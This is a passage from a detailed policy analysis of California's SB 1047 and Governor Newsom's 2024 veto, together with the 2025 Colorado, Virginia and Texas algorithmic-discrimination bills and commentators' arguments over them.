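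Other supporters wrote for people who didn't share Mowshowitz's fears. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that people didn't have to expect a sudden AI takeover to support the bill. He thought it would do the most good if the dangers grew gradually, and he compared its protection against a sudden takeover to tissue paper in front of a tank.

Reliable reader numbers don't seem to exist for either side. Alexander recommended Mowshowitz's spring post and the Asterisk version to Astral Codex Ten readers, much as Cowen's link had brought readers to Ball in February. The only hint of how well the guides worked comes from someone else's informal survey, which Mowshowitz cited in August. Only about 25% of the people asked were confident that no official could lower the $100 million threshold. Mowshowitz didn't say how many people were asked or how they were chosen,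 but he wrote that the result made him realize how many objections were based on something the bill didn't allow.

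## Which critics' arguments Newsom's veto message adopted, September 2024

Brookings had asked Newsom to judge SB 1047 by its text. He vetoed the bill on September 29, one day before his deadline, and explained why in a short message to the state Senate. Some of the message's arguments had been around since the spring, and one had come mostly from the bill's supporters.

### The "chilling effect"

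Twelve days earlier, on September 17, Newsom had given a different reason for hesitating when he appeared with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at its Dreamforce conference. Lazzaro (2024), in *California Governor’s desk overflows with AI bills as state leads the charge*, quotes him as worrying about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community." Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) adds that he didn't want California to lose its dominance in AI. He was also weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and he called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical."

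Ball, Li and Andreessen Horowitz had already made much the same case about open-weight models. But Newsom's veto message doesn't mention open source, and in its best-known passage he complains that the bill covered too few models.

### Cost and computing power

Newsom (2024) wrote that a question "key to the debate" was whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation needed to develop a model, or whether the state should "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors."

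Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had made a similar complaint in March in *AI safety is not a model property*. They wrote that policymakers were looking for the amount of training compute at which a model becomes dangerous enough to regulate, and had settled on 10^26 operations "rather arbitrarily." Chau had also criticized the number as a moving target.

Newsom was right that cost and computing power decided which developers had duties under the bill, but its ban on releasing a model depended on risk. The final text also required the Government Operations Agency to keep the compute threshold aimed at models posing a "significant risk" of critical harm, though the agency couldn't change the $100 million cost condition.

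Under a threshold based on risk alone, a developer might not find out whether the law applied until it had finished training. The "similar performance" clause that Ball attacked and Wiener deleted had come closer to what Newsom seemed to want.

### Smaller models

Newsom wrote that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous."

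Newsom was right about what the bill covered. A company that spent $5 million training a model on genetic data would have had no duties as a developer, whatever the model could do. But the bill's best-known critics had spent the spring and summer demanding that Wiener leave small companies alone. The bill's supporters came closer to Newsom's complaint. Mowshowitz, for one, had complained in June that the $100 million test would leave stronger models uncovered.

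This argument fits badly with the rest of the opposition's case. Pelosi, for example, thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, but he had just suggested that their models might be too dangerous to leave out of regulation.

Ball gave the best defense of the argument on a Lawfare podcast, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). He found the message confusing and full of contradictions, but thought Newsom had a point about thresholds. OpenAI's o1 models, released in mid-September, write out thousands of words of hidden reasoning before they reply. This uses more computing power per answer but improves the answers, so a developer can get a better model without a bigger training run. Ball said the o1 models were the most capable on the market by benchmark scores, yet didn't appear to meet SB 1047's threshold, and that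 o1-mini might be surprisingly small.

This is good evidence that training compute was becoming a worse guide to capability. It is weaker evidence for Newsom's claim about specialized models, because o1 was a general-purpose model from one of the richest AI developers. Ball was also inferring o1's size from outside the company.

Even if small models were just as dangerous, that would be a strange reason to veto rules for large ones. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who hosted the podcast, said the argument would, if anything, support regulating all models. Newsom's sentence makes more sense with its ending, "at the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public. On that reading, he was objecting that the bill burdened the most useful models and still missed some of the danger. This argument is coherent, but it depends on how likely small models are to cause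 a catastrophe, and Newsom gave no example of one that might.

### Uses and "basic functions"

Newsom also objected that the bill didn't consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments," made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Critics had long made this objection. *California's AI Act Vetoed*, an article in Communications of the ACM, attributes the general objection to Google, Meta, OpenAI, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

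Narayanan and Kapoor had given the fullest version of the argument. Their main example, like Ball's, was a phishing email. The only malicious part of such an email is the page it links to, and the model that writes the email has no access to that page. A developer could therefore prevent phishing emails only by stopping the model from writing emails at all. They made a similar argument about biological weapons. Most of a would-be attacker's questions would be ordinary biology questions, so a model guaranteed never to help would have to refuse nearly all bioengineering requests. They wanted most defenses placed outside the model, for example in email scanners.

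Lee (2024) made the same argument in *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* the day after the veto, too late to have influenced it. He imagined a legislator in 1984 who requires chipmakers to test every new chip for dangerous uses. The same image sensor can go into a phone or into a spy camera hidden in a locker room, so testing the sensor reveals little about whether anyone will be harmed. Lee wanted rules for finished systems, such as self-driving cars and medical apps. He didn't think this settled how strict the rules should be, and he conceded that SB 1047 was in some ways a light-touch bill.

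The argument is strong for everyday misuse but weaker for the disasters SB 1047 was about. A hospital that uses AI can follow rules for hospitals, but a terrorist who uses an open-weight model to design a pathogen won't follow rules for deployers. Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody can enforce such rules once the weights are public. One of Lee's readers wrote that regulating finished systems would be enough if AI were only as dangerous as computer chips, but that the law should treat its components more like fissile material if AI might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. The two sides mostly disagree about which comparison is right.

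Narayanan and Kapoor had limited their claim mainly to misuse, allowed exceptions such as child sexual abuse material, and did not think that testing models was useless. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some precautions belong with the model and others with the system or its setting, and that a blanket rule against either was unhelpful. His view seems right, and it fits SB 1047 better than Newsom's either-or framing does.

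Newsom's description of the bill was mostly accurate on this point. The bill had no special rules for hospitals, employers or personal data. But it took some account of context by letting developers consider safeguards when they tested a model, and by excluding harms from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to them.

Newsom's next claim, that the bill "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performs them, was misleading. The bill would have regulated the model's developer, not each use of the model. A small accounting firm that sorted invoices with a covered model would have had no duties under the bill, and the developer would have had the same duties whether its customers sorted invoices or ran power plants. Newsom was right only in that a developer couldn't have escaped the bill by showing that its customers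 did only harmless work. Rules for particular uses can easily burden more people than rules for developers, as Ball warned the day after the veto.

### Evidence

Newsom wrote that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science," and that SB 1047 was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." This wording is close to that of the bill's opponents in Congress. Lofgren had complained to Wiener in August that the bill's requirements lacked evidence. *Need to Know*, a post in From the New World, quotes House Science Committee Democrats objecting to a focus on "hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks." Newsom drew the same contrast at Dreamforce, and in the veto message he praised federal work on "demonstrable risks to public safety."

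The shared words suggest that Newsom or his staff had read the letters, but many people in the debate used the same language. Lofgren approved of the veto. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she repeated that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data."

Krishnan, in Strange Loop Canon's *AI bill vetoed, what's next*, also asked for evidence. He thought regulating in advance should require forecasts of what larger models would do, about as rigorous and specific as climate research. He saw no evidence yet that a model would improve itself out of human control or cause a disaster on its own. He thought regulators should concentrate on malicious people using AI, for example to hack the power grid or develop a biological weapon, and credited Newsom with doing that. But SB 1047 covered those same crimes, and the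 signed bills in the list Krishnan quoted from Newsom's office were mostly about deepfakes, watermarks, misinformation and protecting children and workers.

Newsom was right that nobody had produced a reliable forecast of AI capabilities for California's legislators. But the bill would have supplied some of the missing evidence. Developers would have had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. They would also have had to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that Newsom cited as an example of evidence-based work.

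Ball said on the podcast that the public argument was about where AI capabilities were heading, and that people inside the leading companies knew much more about this than he did. He therefore wanted transparency first and other rules later. If the problem was a lack of evidence, Newsom had a good reason to object to the ban on releasing risky models but a poor one to object to the disclosure requirements. However, he could only sign or veto the whole bill.

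### What he rejected and what he left out

Newsom rejected two of the opponents' arguments. "To those who say there's no problem here to solve," he wrote, "I disagree." He also disagreed that California had no role in regulating national security risks from AI. OpenAI had argued that such risks were a matter for Congress, and Lofgren repeated on the day of the veto that she wanted federal rules. Newsom wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress did nothing.

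Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and added, "Safety protocols must be adopted." SB 1047 would have required large developers to adopt such protocols. In Hyperdimensional, Ball called the veto wise because the bill tried to do too much at once, but he warned readers not to assume that Newsom had given up on regulating AI.

Newsom never mentioned most of the points that newsletter writers had argued over in detail:

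- perjury
- "reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care"
- the shutdown requirement
- open-weight models and their derivatives

Newsom's veto message understandably left out the perjury provisions and the shutdown requirement, since amendments had already removed the former and limited the latter to copies that developers controlled. It is more surprising that he didn't mention the liability standard, whose meaning was still uncertain. His omission of open-weight models is the most surprising, because he had raised them himself on September 17 and the final bill still made developers responsible for taking reasonable care over other people's modified copies. He may have seen that it would be awkward to object in one message both that the bill frightened developers and that it exempted too many of them.

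Newsom mentioned the Board of Frontier Models but exaggerated its role when he said its purpose was "to oversee the development of these models."

### Explanations for the veto

Few of the writers who followed the bill believed the whole message. Kelsey Piper, an AI journalist, asked whether a single person in California thought Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 because it wasn't comprehensive enough. She saw good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, including keeping it easy for startups to compete, and blamed the veto on lobbyists. Mowshowitz considered the preference for regulating uses a real but mistaken position, and he didn't believe the complaint about small models. He thought Newsom was motivated by concern for the industry, pressure from lobbyists, a presidential campaign, or some mixture of these.

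Some opponents of the bill were just as skeptical. Techdirt's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse* described the message as Newsom's attempt to "PR his way through the decision" and to sound tough on AI.

Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI policy, took Newsom at his word and was alarmed. He thought Newsom now wanted a law covering models of all sizes, and that opponents would regret rejecting a narrow bill. He partly blamed the slogan that safety isn't a model property. Krishnan also believed the message, but welcomed it.

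There is some evidence that Newsom sincerely preferred to regulate uses of AI. By his own count, he signed 17 other AI bills from the same session, many of them about particular uses. He also appointed a group of experts to study guardrails for deploying AI. But in 2025 he signed SB 53, which again uses a training compute threshold to define frontier models, so the threshold can't have been an absolute obstacle. He may have changed his mind, or accepted the threshold because SB 53's duties were lighter.

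The lobbying's effect is hard to measure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator publicly opposed the bill, and the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* argued that it would bring European-style stagnation to California. Ball didn't know of any federal policymaker who had come out in favor of the bill. He thought members of Congress had a legitimate reason to get involved because it would in practice have regulated AI companies nationwide.

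Newsom said a few days before the veto that the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was." This makes him sound open to persuasion by the bill's supporters as well as its critics. The supporters included Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and many Hollywood celebrities. Newsom also didn't always side with the industry. The same year, he signed a law restricting addictive social media feeds for minors, despite opposition from Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, which had both fought SB 1047.

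The theory that Newsom's national ambitions influenced the veto has the least support. Rozenshtein raised it on the podcast but said he had "no idea" whether those ambitions mattered. No document shows that they did, and the polls complicate the theory.

### The poll

Ball suspected that Newsom timed the veto to coincide with a San Francisco 49ers football game so that fewer people would notice. Mowshowitz thought Newsom would have had a reason to hide it, because the bill was popular.

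The best evidence on voters' views of SB 1047 comes from a poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI). Critics had accused the group of wording its earlier questions to favor the bill, so it wrote new ones with Ball, who opposed it. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* presents the poll as a partnership between the two sides. The pollsters varied the order of the arguments for and against the bill. They found 62% of California voters in favor and 25% against, with majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans in favor. An earlier AIPI poll had found 59% in favor and 20% against, so the earlier wording probably made little difference.

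Support varied widely with the wording of the question. In a poll that opponents released in August, respondents were told the rules might drive companies and jobs out of California, and only 28% supported the bill. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) also cited a survey of California voters that found 77% in favor. Ball's involvement makes the 62% figure the most credible of these, but the range from 28% to 77% suggests that many people were forming an opinion as they read the question.

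Voters can support a bill without caring much about it, so a governor may lose little by vetoing it. Ball also argued that a bill's popularity doesn't show whether it's a good law. Still, the veto was an odd way to please voters. Ambition explains it better if Newsom was thinking about donors or his reputation as a friend of the technology industry.

### The share-price test

Opponents had predicted that SB 1047 would seriously damage California's AI industry, and Mowshowitz checked the stock market for signs that investors agreed. If they did, AI companies' shares should have risen whenever the bill became less likely to pass. On September 17, the day of the "chilling effect" remark, its odds on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46% to 20%. He saw no substantial movement in share prices that day, or on Monday, September 30, when trading resumed after the veto.

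The September 17 result is weak because of the timing. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom Fireside Chat with Salesforce Chair & CEO Marc Benioff* (2024) lists a 3 p.m. start in San Francisco, two hours after regular trading ended in New York. If Newsom's remark caused the fall in the odds, that day's chart couldn't show how investors reacted. The next day's chart isn't much help either, because the Federal Reserve cut interest rates that afternoon, which affected the whole market.

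Share prices after the veto are a better test. The day before, the bill still had about a one-in-three chance on prediction markets, so investors hadn't fully counted on a veto. If they had expected the law to cut Nvidia's value by 9%, the veto should have raised its shares by about 3%. Instead, Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by an average of about 0.5%, the same as the Nasdaq index.

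This makes it hard to believe that investors expected a disaster for the AI industry. It can't rule out smaller costs, since vetoing a law that would have cut Nvidia's value by 1% would have raised its shares by only a third of a percent, too little to notice on an ordinary day. Mowshowitz also mentioned possible damage to the supply of quartz for computer chips from Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which could have pushed chip shares the other way. Share prices are also a poor guide to the effects on the people Newsom worried about at Dreamforce, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies and the open-source community has no shares.

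## The 2025 algorithmic-discrimination bills and the newsletters' reading of them

Newsom's veto message suggested that he would rather regulate how people use AI than how companies build it. The next day, Ball warned in Hyperdimensional that this approach could bring a huge part of the economy under regulation. Even a mild version would require businesses to write "algorithmic impact assessments," documents describing what a system does and whom it might harm, before using AI for high-stakes decisions. He expected officials to define "high stakes" as loosely as they had defined "critical infrastructure," which includes casinos and ballparks. California already made companies seeking state contracts document all their uses of generative AI, he wrote, and he feared that Western governments were "sleepwalking" toward more such requirements.

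Mowshowitz agreed with him in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He told the small companies and open-source developers celebrating the veto that use-based rules look like the EU's AI Act, with an ever-growing list of things a deployer must prevent or ensure, whether or not they make sense for its business. Lee preferred rules for finished systems, but in *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* he admitted that such rules could easily turn out stricter than SB 1047 and that he shared some of Ball's concerns.

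One state had already passed such a law.

### How Colorado's law worked

Governor Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) on May 17, 2024, and its main duties were due to begin in February 2026. The law was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as the use of an AI system that results in unlawful treatment or impact disfavoring people because of their race, age, disability or another protected trait.

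The act applied to "high-risk" systems. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision about someone's job, schooling, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal help or essential government services, or if it was a "substantial factor" in one. A substantial factor had to come from an AI system, assist in making the decision, and be capable of altering the outcome.

Besides their duty of reasonable care, which covered known or foreseeable risks of discrimination, developers and deployers had more specific duties:

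- Developers had to give deployers documents on the system's training data, limits and testing, publish a summary of how they managed the risks, and report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it.
- Deployers had to run a risk-management program, complete an impact assessment at least once a year, tell people about the system before it helped decide their case, and give anyone who lost out an explanation and a chance to appeal.

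A company that followed these rules would be presumed to have been careful, although the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

Suppose a 12-person company in Denver advertises for a bookkeeper and receives 200 résumés, all from Colorado residents. The owner pastes them into a general-purpose chatbot, asks for the best 20, and reads only those. Hiring is a consequential decision, and the chatbot's list is a substantial factor in it because the list helps the owner decide and eliminates 180 applicants.

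The act's exceptions don't help the owner much. One covered systems intended for "a narrow procedural task," which might include alphabetizing the résumés but hardly choosing the best ones. Another covered chatbots whose usage policy forbade discriminatory content, but not once a chatbot became a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

The company's small size would have helped more, because a deployer with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk-management program, the impact assessment and the public statement on its website if it met several conditions. One was that it used the system for the intended uses its developer had disclosed. If the chatbot's developer had not listed hiring among those uses, the company might have lost the exemption and had to meet all three requirements.

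Even with the exemption, the owner would have had to tell all 200 applicants about the chatbot before deciding whom to hire. After hiring one, the owner would have had to give the other 199 a statement of the main reasons for rejecting them, how the chatbot contributed, and what data it used. Each could have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review of the appeal if technically feasible. If most of them had appealed, the owner would have ended up reading most of the résumés.

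### Ball's essay and the dozen states

Ball (2025), in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, used a similar example. He asked whether filtering résumés with ChatGPT would make ChatGPT a substantial factor and answered, "Maybe!" Under Colorado's definition, the answer was closer to yes. He also asked about an employer who promotes a job on social media, where the platform's algorithm might show it mostly to young people. That case is much less clear. Ball reported that a Colorado task force still had "firm disagreement" about the definition after months of meetings.

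Lee sent the essay, dated February 13, 2025, to his own readers with a note calling this potentially the most important AI policy fight of the year.

Ball wrote in his introduction that more than a dozen states were "implementing" laws like the AI Act, though he explained further down that only Colorado had passed one. His list of states considering similar bills has twelve entries, including California, where legislation was still "forthcoming," and Iowa, whose bill had no number yet. Lee wrote more accurately in the note that a dozen legislatures were considering such laws.

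### The European wording

Ball's best evidence that the text came from Europe is a list of exceptions in the Virginia bill. The EU AI Act exempts systems in its high-risk areas if they perform only certain minor tasks. The January 27 House version of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025) exempted systems for nearly the same tasks, and Colorado had done so for two of them.

| Excused job | EU AI Act | Virginia | Colorado |
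|---|---|---|---|
| "Narrow procedural task" | Yes | Same words | Same words |
| Improving "the result of a previously completed human activity" | Yes | Same words | No |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Only if the system isn't meant to replace or influence a human assessment "without proper human review" | Yes, without that condition | Yes, with nearly the same condition |
| Preparing for an assessment | Yes | Nearly the same words | No |

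Ball was right that Virginia's bill borrowed from the AI Act, because two legislatures would not independently write a phrase like "the result of a previously completed human activity". But the copied clauses take systems out of the law, so they made Virginia's bill lighter. Virginia also dropped the European condition about human review and did not copy the AI Act's rule that a system in a high-risk area always counts as high-risk if it profiles people.

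Ball also compared the impact assessments. The state and European versions ask for much the same information, but the states' requirement covered more private companies. The AI Act requires its fundamental-rights assessment mainly from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers. An ordinary employer with 60 workers would have had to write an assessment for its résumé software in Colorado but not in France.

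Ball's ChatGPT example fits Virginia's bill poorly, although he quoted the bill at length. The bill covered only systems "specifically intended to autonomously make" a consequential decision or be a substantial factor in one. A factor was substantial only if it was the "principal basis" for the decision, meaning that no person had reviewed it or given it meaningful consideration. The bill also excluded question-answering chatbots with an acceptable-use policy, without the condition that made Colorado's version of this exception useless to the Denver company. Ogletree, an employment law firm, thought the words about autonomy significantly narrowed the bill. Those words were in the bill from the start and remained in a later text in AGORA's *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* (2025).

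Ball made a plainer mistake when he wrote that anyone could sue under Virginia's bill. The introduced version and the January 27 version both ruled out private lawsuits and left enforcement to the attorney general. The penalty was up to $1,000 per violation, or up to $10,000 if willful. The mistake weakens his argument that American litigiousness could make the state bills worse than the European law.

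### The working group and the Texas bill

Ball thought so many similar bills could not have appeared by chance. In *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (2024), an open letter published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, about 60 legislators confirmed that they had been working together since 2022 and wrote that they planned to release draft model bills by early January. The signers included the sponsors of the Colorado, Virginia and Texas bills. The New Mexico Legislature also posted an overview of Colorado's act on its website.

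The role of the nonprofit that convened the group is less certain. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank funded mostly by companies, described itself as a "neutral convenor" for more than 200 state lawmakers. Thierer challenged its chief executive about this on social media in January. Ball then pointed out that forum staff members had written op-eds supporting the bills and that legislators had thanked them publicly. He admitted that nobody could say who had led the effort, but he found it hard to believe the forum had been entirely neutral.

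Ball also wrote that nearly every legislator on the group's steering committee had introduced a discrimination bill. The forum's October 2024 list names ten legislators, but four of them came from Alaska, Florida and Minnesota, which are not among the states Ball listed. So at most six of the ten had introduced one, which is a large share but not nearly all of them.

The forum replied on February 25, the day it withdrew from the group. It denied importing European-style regulation and said it had played no role in the Texas bill. According to its statement, the sponsor, Republican representative Giovanni Capriglione, had worked on the bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank once led by President Trump's agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins. The forum had an obvious interest in distancing itself from the bill, but the foundation could easily have contradicted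 its account.

The statement doesn't explain where the Texas wording came from. Capriglione sat on the steering committee and signed the open letter, and Ball wrote that Capriglione's bill borrowed heavily from the AI Act's list of banned uses. Both accounts could be true, since a conservative think tank can help write a bill with European clauses. But if the forum's account is right, it complicates Ball's history of the bills, in which concern about algorithmic discrimination came mainly from the left.

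### The 17 percent

Ball wrote that complying with the AI Act could raise a company's AI costs by up to 17%, whether it built the systems or only used them, and credited the figure to the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. He took it as a rough guide to what the state bills would cost.

The number comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which CEPS and two consultancies wrote for the European Commission. They estimated the cost of five requirements in the proposed law, covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. Colorado's act only partly overlapped with this list. For example, it made developers document how they had tested a system but set no standard of accuracy.

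Another critic of regulation had already used the 17% figure in 2021. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release from the Center for Data Innovation, said the law would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), written by the same researchers as the study, objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which they assumed were about 10% of all AI systems, and applied in full only to companies that weren't already meeting any of the requirements.

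If companies spend $100 million on AI and $10 million of it goes to high-risk systems, a 17% cost on those systems comes to $1.7 million, or 1.7% of their total AI spending. Companies that already test their systems and keep records would pay less.

Ball softened his claim by adding that CEPS thought compliance costs of 5–15% of overall AI spending were more normal. In CEPS's reply, however, that range is the Commission's estimate of the share of AI systems that would count as high-risk. Ball seems to have mistaken it for the cost of compliance.

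Mueller defended his figures in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). They included the cost of a quality management system, which CEPS put at €193,000 to €330,000 for a company setting one up from scratch. Commission staff had left that cost out because they thought most companies making AI systems already had such a system. Mueller said the debate depended on how much AI would count as high-risk.

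Ball had a good point on that question, because the study came out before ChatGPT. The same chatbot can draft emails and rank job applicants, so under a definition as broad as Colorado's, far more than 10% of business AI might sometimes count as high-risk.

A percentage of AI spending is also a poor measure of compliance costs for small companies. A $20-a-month chatbot subscription costs $240 a year. If the Denver owner spent ten hours on notices and explanations, at $50 an hour, that work would cost $500, more than twice as much as the software. At the other extreme, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that proposed European duties for general-purpose models would add between 0.07% and 1.34% to the cost of building one. Those duties differed from Colorado's, but the comparison suggests that no single percentage can describe compliance costs for both a model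 developer and a company with one job to fill.

### The case for the bills

Ball acknowledged that some of the research on biased algorithms was "quite damning." Hospitals had used a system that recommended care for patients based on past spending. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the system recommended less care for them. Ball called this poor design but doubted that it justified importing the AI Act. Renda and colleagues, whose cost estimate he relied on, described bias and discrimination as perhaps the most widely documented risk that AI poses to fundamental rights.

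His facial recognition example was weaker. He cited a Washington Post survey of police departments that found eight false arrests among thousands of arrests, and he guessed that people make such mistakes more often than software does. This shows little about the bills, because neither Colorado nor Virginia listed arrests as consequential decisions. Virginia's bill might not have covered the hospital case either, since it exempted hospitals and similar providers when an AI system's recommendation required a health-care provider to act on it.

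Ball's main argument was that existing civil rights and consumer protection law already punishes discrimination, whether or not software is involved. This is largely true, and Colorado's definition covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact. But existing law depends on someone noticing the discrimination. Suppose half of the 200 applicants in Denver are women, and the chatbot picks 14 men and 6 women. The women's selection rate is 6%, which is 43% of the men's 14%. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 80% as a rough warning sign in hiring.

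A rejected woman would see only her own rejection, and without a notice she wouldn't know that a chatbot had read her résumé. She could demand the other results in a lawsuit, but she would first need grounds to sue. The main federal law on job discrimination doesn't apply to employers with fewer than 15 workers, so it wouldn't help her, though state law might.

She would have learned about the chatbot from Colorado's notice, and how it had contributed to the decision from the explanation. In their open letter, the legislators argued that people have a right to know when AI is making a consequential decision about them. They also argued that distrust would slow the adoption of AI, and cited a Pew survey in which 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about it. They offered no evidence in the letter that impact assessments reduce discrimination. The case for telling applicants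 about the software therefore looks stronger than the case for a yearly assessment, which most applicants would never see.

Consumer groups had the opposite complaint from Ball's. They objected that the bills waived their requirements if there was "sufficient human review," so a company could have one employee rubber-stamp whatever the software recommended, according to a news article the R Street Institute reposted as *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*. The article also says that Workday, a human resources software company, had endorsed the working group's efforts while facing a lawsuit over alleged discrimination involving one of its hiring tools.

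New York City's earlier law on hiring software gave the groups reason to worry. Ball himself wrote that businesses could avoid it by having someone take even a cursory look at the software's recommendations. But the objection doesn't fit Colorado's law well, because the phrase "sufficient human review" appeared only in its exception for systems that detect patterns in past decisions. An owner who glanced at the chatbot's picks and approved them would still have been covered, because the picks could alter the outcome.

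The objection fits Virginia's bill much better. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation* read that bill as covering only systems that operate without human oversight. A court might not have accepted a manager approving 180 rejections in five minutes as oversight, since the bill mentioned "meaningful consideration by a human," but the bill didn't define "meaningful."

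## What happened to the discrimination bills, 2025 to 2026

When Ball's essay came out on February 13, 2025, Virginia's bill was about a week from its final votes, and the Texas sponsor was still defending his bill. Within six weeks, the Texas sponsor had given up his bill, Virginia's governor had vetoed that state's bill, and the nonprofit that convened the legislators' working group had withdrawn from it.

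### The Future of Privacy Forum withdraws

The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, was the first to withdraw its support from the group. On February 25 its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, wrote that critics of state AI legislation had made "inaccurate claims" on social media and elsewhere. He said the forum was withdrawing so that misperceptions about the group wouldn't spread to the forum's other work.

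He did not concede any substantive point. Besides denying any part in the Texas bill, he responded to a charge about public money by writing that more than 90% of the forum's funding came from the private sector. He said the government grants mentioned in a recent op-ed paid for work on privacy technology and cross-border data flows, not for the group. He also agreed with Vice President JD Vance that European-style regulation would not work in the United States.

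According to the Future of Privacy Forum's Q&A page, *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, a steering committee of legislators chose the group's topics, and the forum helped find speakers. Members could file bills or release model bills on their own initiative, without the forum's endorsement. This is consistent with both Polonetsky's account and Ball's suspicion, since the forum could have helped a dozen legislators settle on the same text without writing any of it. Outsiders can't easily check, because the participants had agreed not to reveal who said what.

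Princeton University later offered legislators another place to meet. *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025) announced an invitation-only first meeting for September 26, 2025, with a steering committee of legislators and a focus on "knowledge building rather than outcomes." It presented the forum as a new body and didn't mention the old group, so the forum does not appear to be that group's successor.

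### Texas starts again

The original Texas bill, HB 1709, would have outlawed some uses of AI. It would also have placed heavy compliance duties on developers and deployers of high-risk systems, Meyer (2025) reported in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*. Capriglione had defended it against free-market critics by citing "algorithmic biases" and "censorship concerns." On March 14 he filed a replacement, HB 149, under the same name.

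The new bill had no category of high-risk systems and required no impact assessments. It prohibited developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate," and added that "disparate impact alone is not sufficient to show intent." Disparate impact means that a practice hurts one group more than another, whatever its purpose.

If the company with the 200 résumés were in Texas and its chatbot again picked 14 men and 6 women, that result alone would not show a violation. The attorney general would need evidence that someone had intended the software to favor men. An employer that never checked for bias would not violate the bill, though older discrimination laws would still apply. Kim Miller of MultiState, quoted in CIO Dive, said nobody would have to "actively ensure" that an AI system wasn't producing discriminatory effects.

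Pluribus News misreported this clause, writing that "disparate treatment" alone would not prove intent. Disparate treatment usually means treating people differently because of a protected trait, so a bill with that wording would have been almost impossible to enforce.

Other parts of HB 149 were broader. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, as Capriglione filed it in March, barred online platforms from using AI to block or demote users for their political speech. It also gave consumers a right to an explanation and an appeal when an AI decision harmed their health, welfare, safety or fundamental rights. The appeal resembled Colorado's, but the bill's definition of a consumer excluded anyone acting in an "employment context," so a rejected job applicant probably could not have used it. Companies would have had 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general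 could sue. Fines would have ranged from $10,000 for a violation the company failed to fix, up to $200,000 for one that could not be fixed.

The Texas House passed an amended version 146–3 on April 23, according to TCAI's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025), and Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on June 22. The final text, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, applies to anyone who does business in Texas or develops or deploys an AI system there. It kept the intent test but dropped the right to appeal and the rule about political speech on platforms. Most of its remaining restrictions concern government agencies, which must, for example, tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

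### Virginia's veto

Governor Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 on March 24, after it passed the Senate 21–19 and the House 51–47. He could have returned it with amendments instead, and its sponsor, Michelle Maldonado, had said she was open to more changes. The House sustained the veto on April 2.

Youngkin gave short, general reasons in *Governor's Veto* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025). He wrote that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and libel already protected consumers. He called the bill a "rigid framework" for a fast-moving industry and said it would burden small firms without legal departments and reduce jobs and investment in the state.

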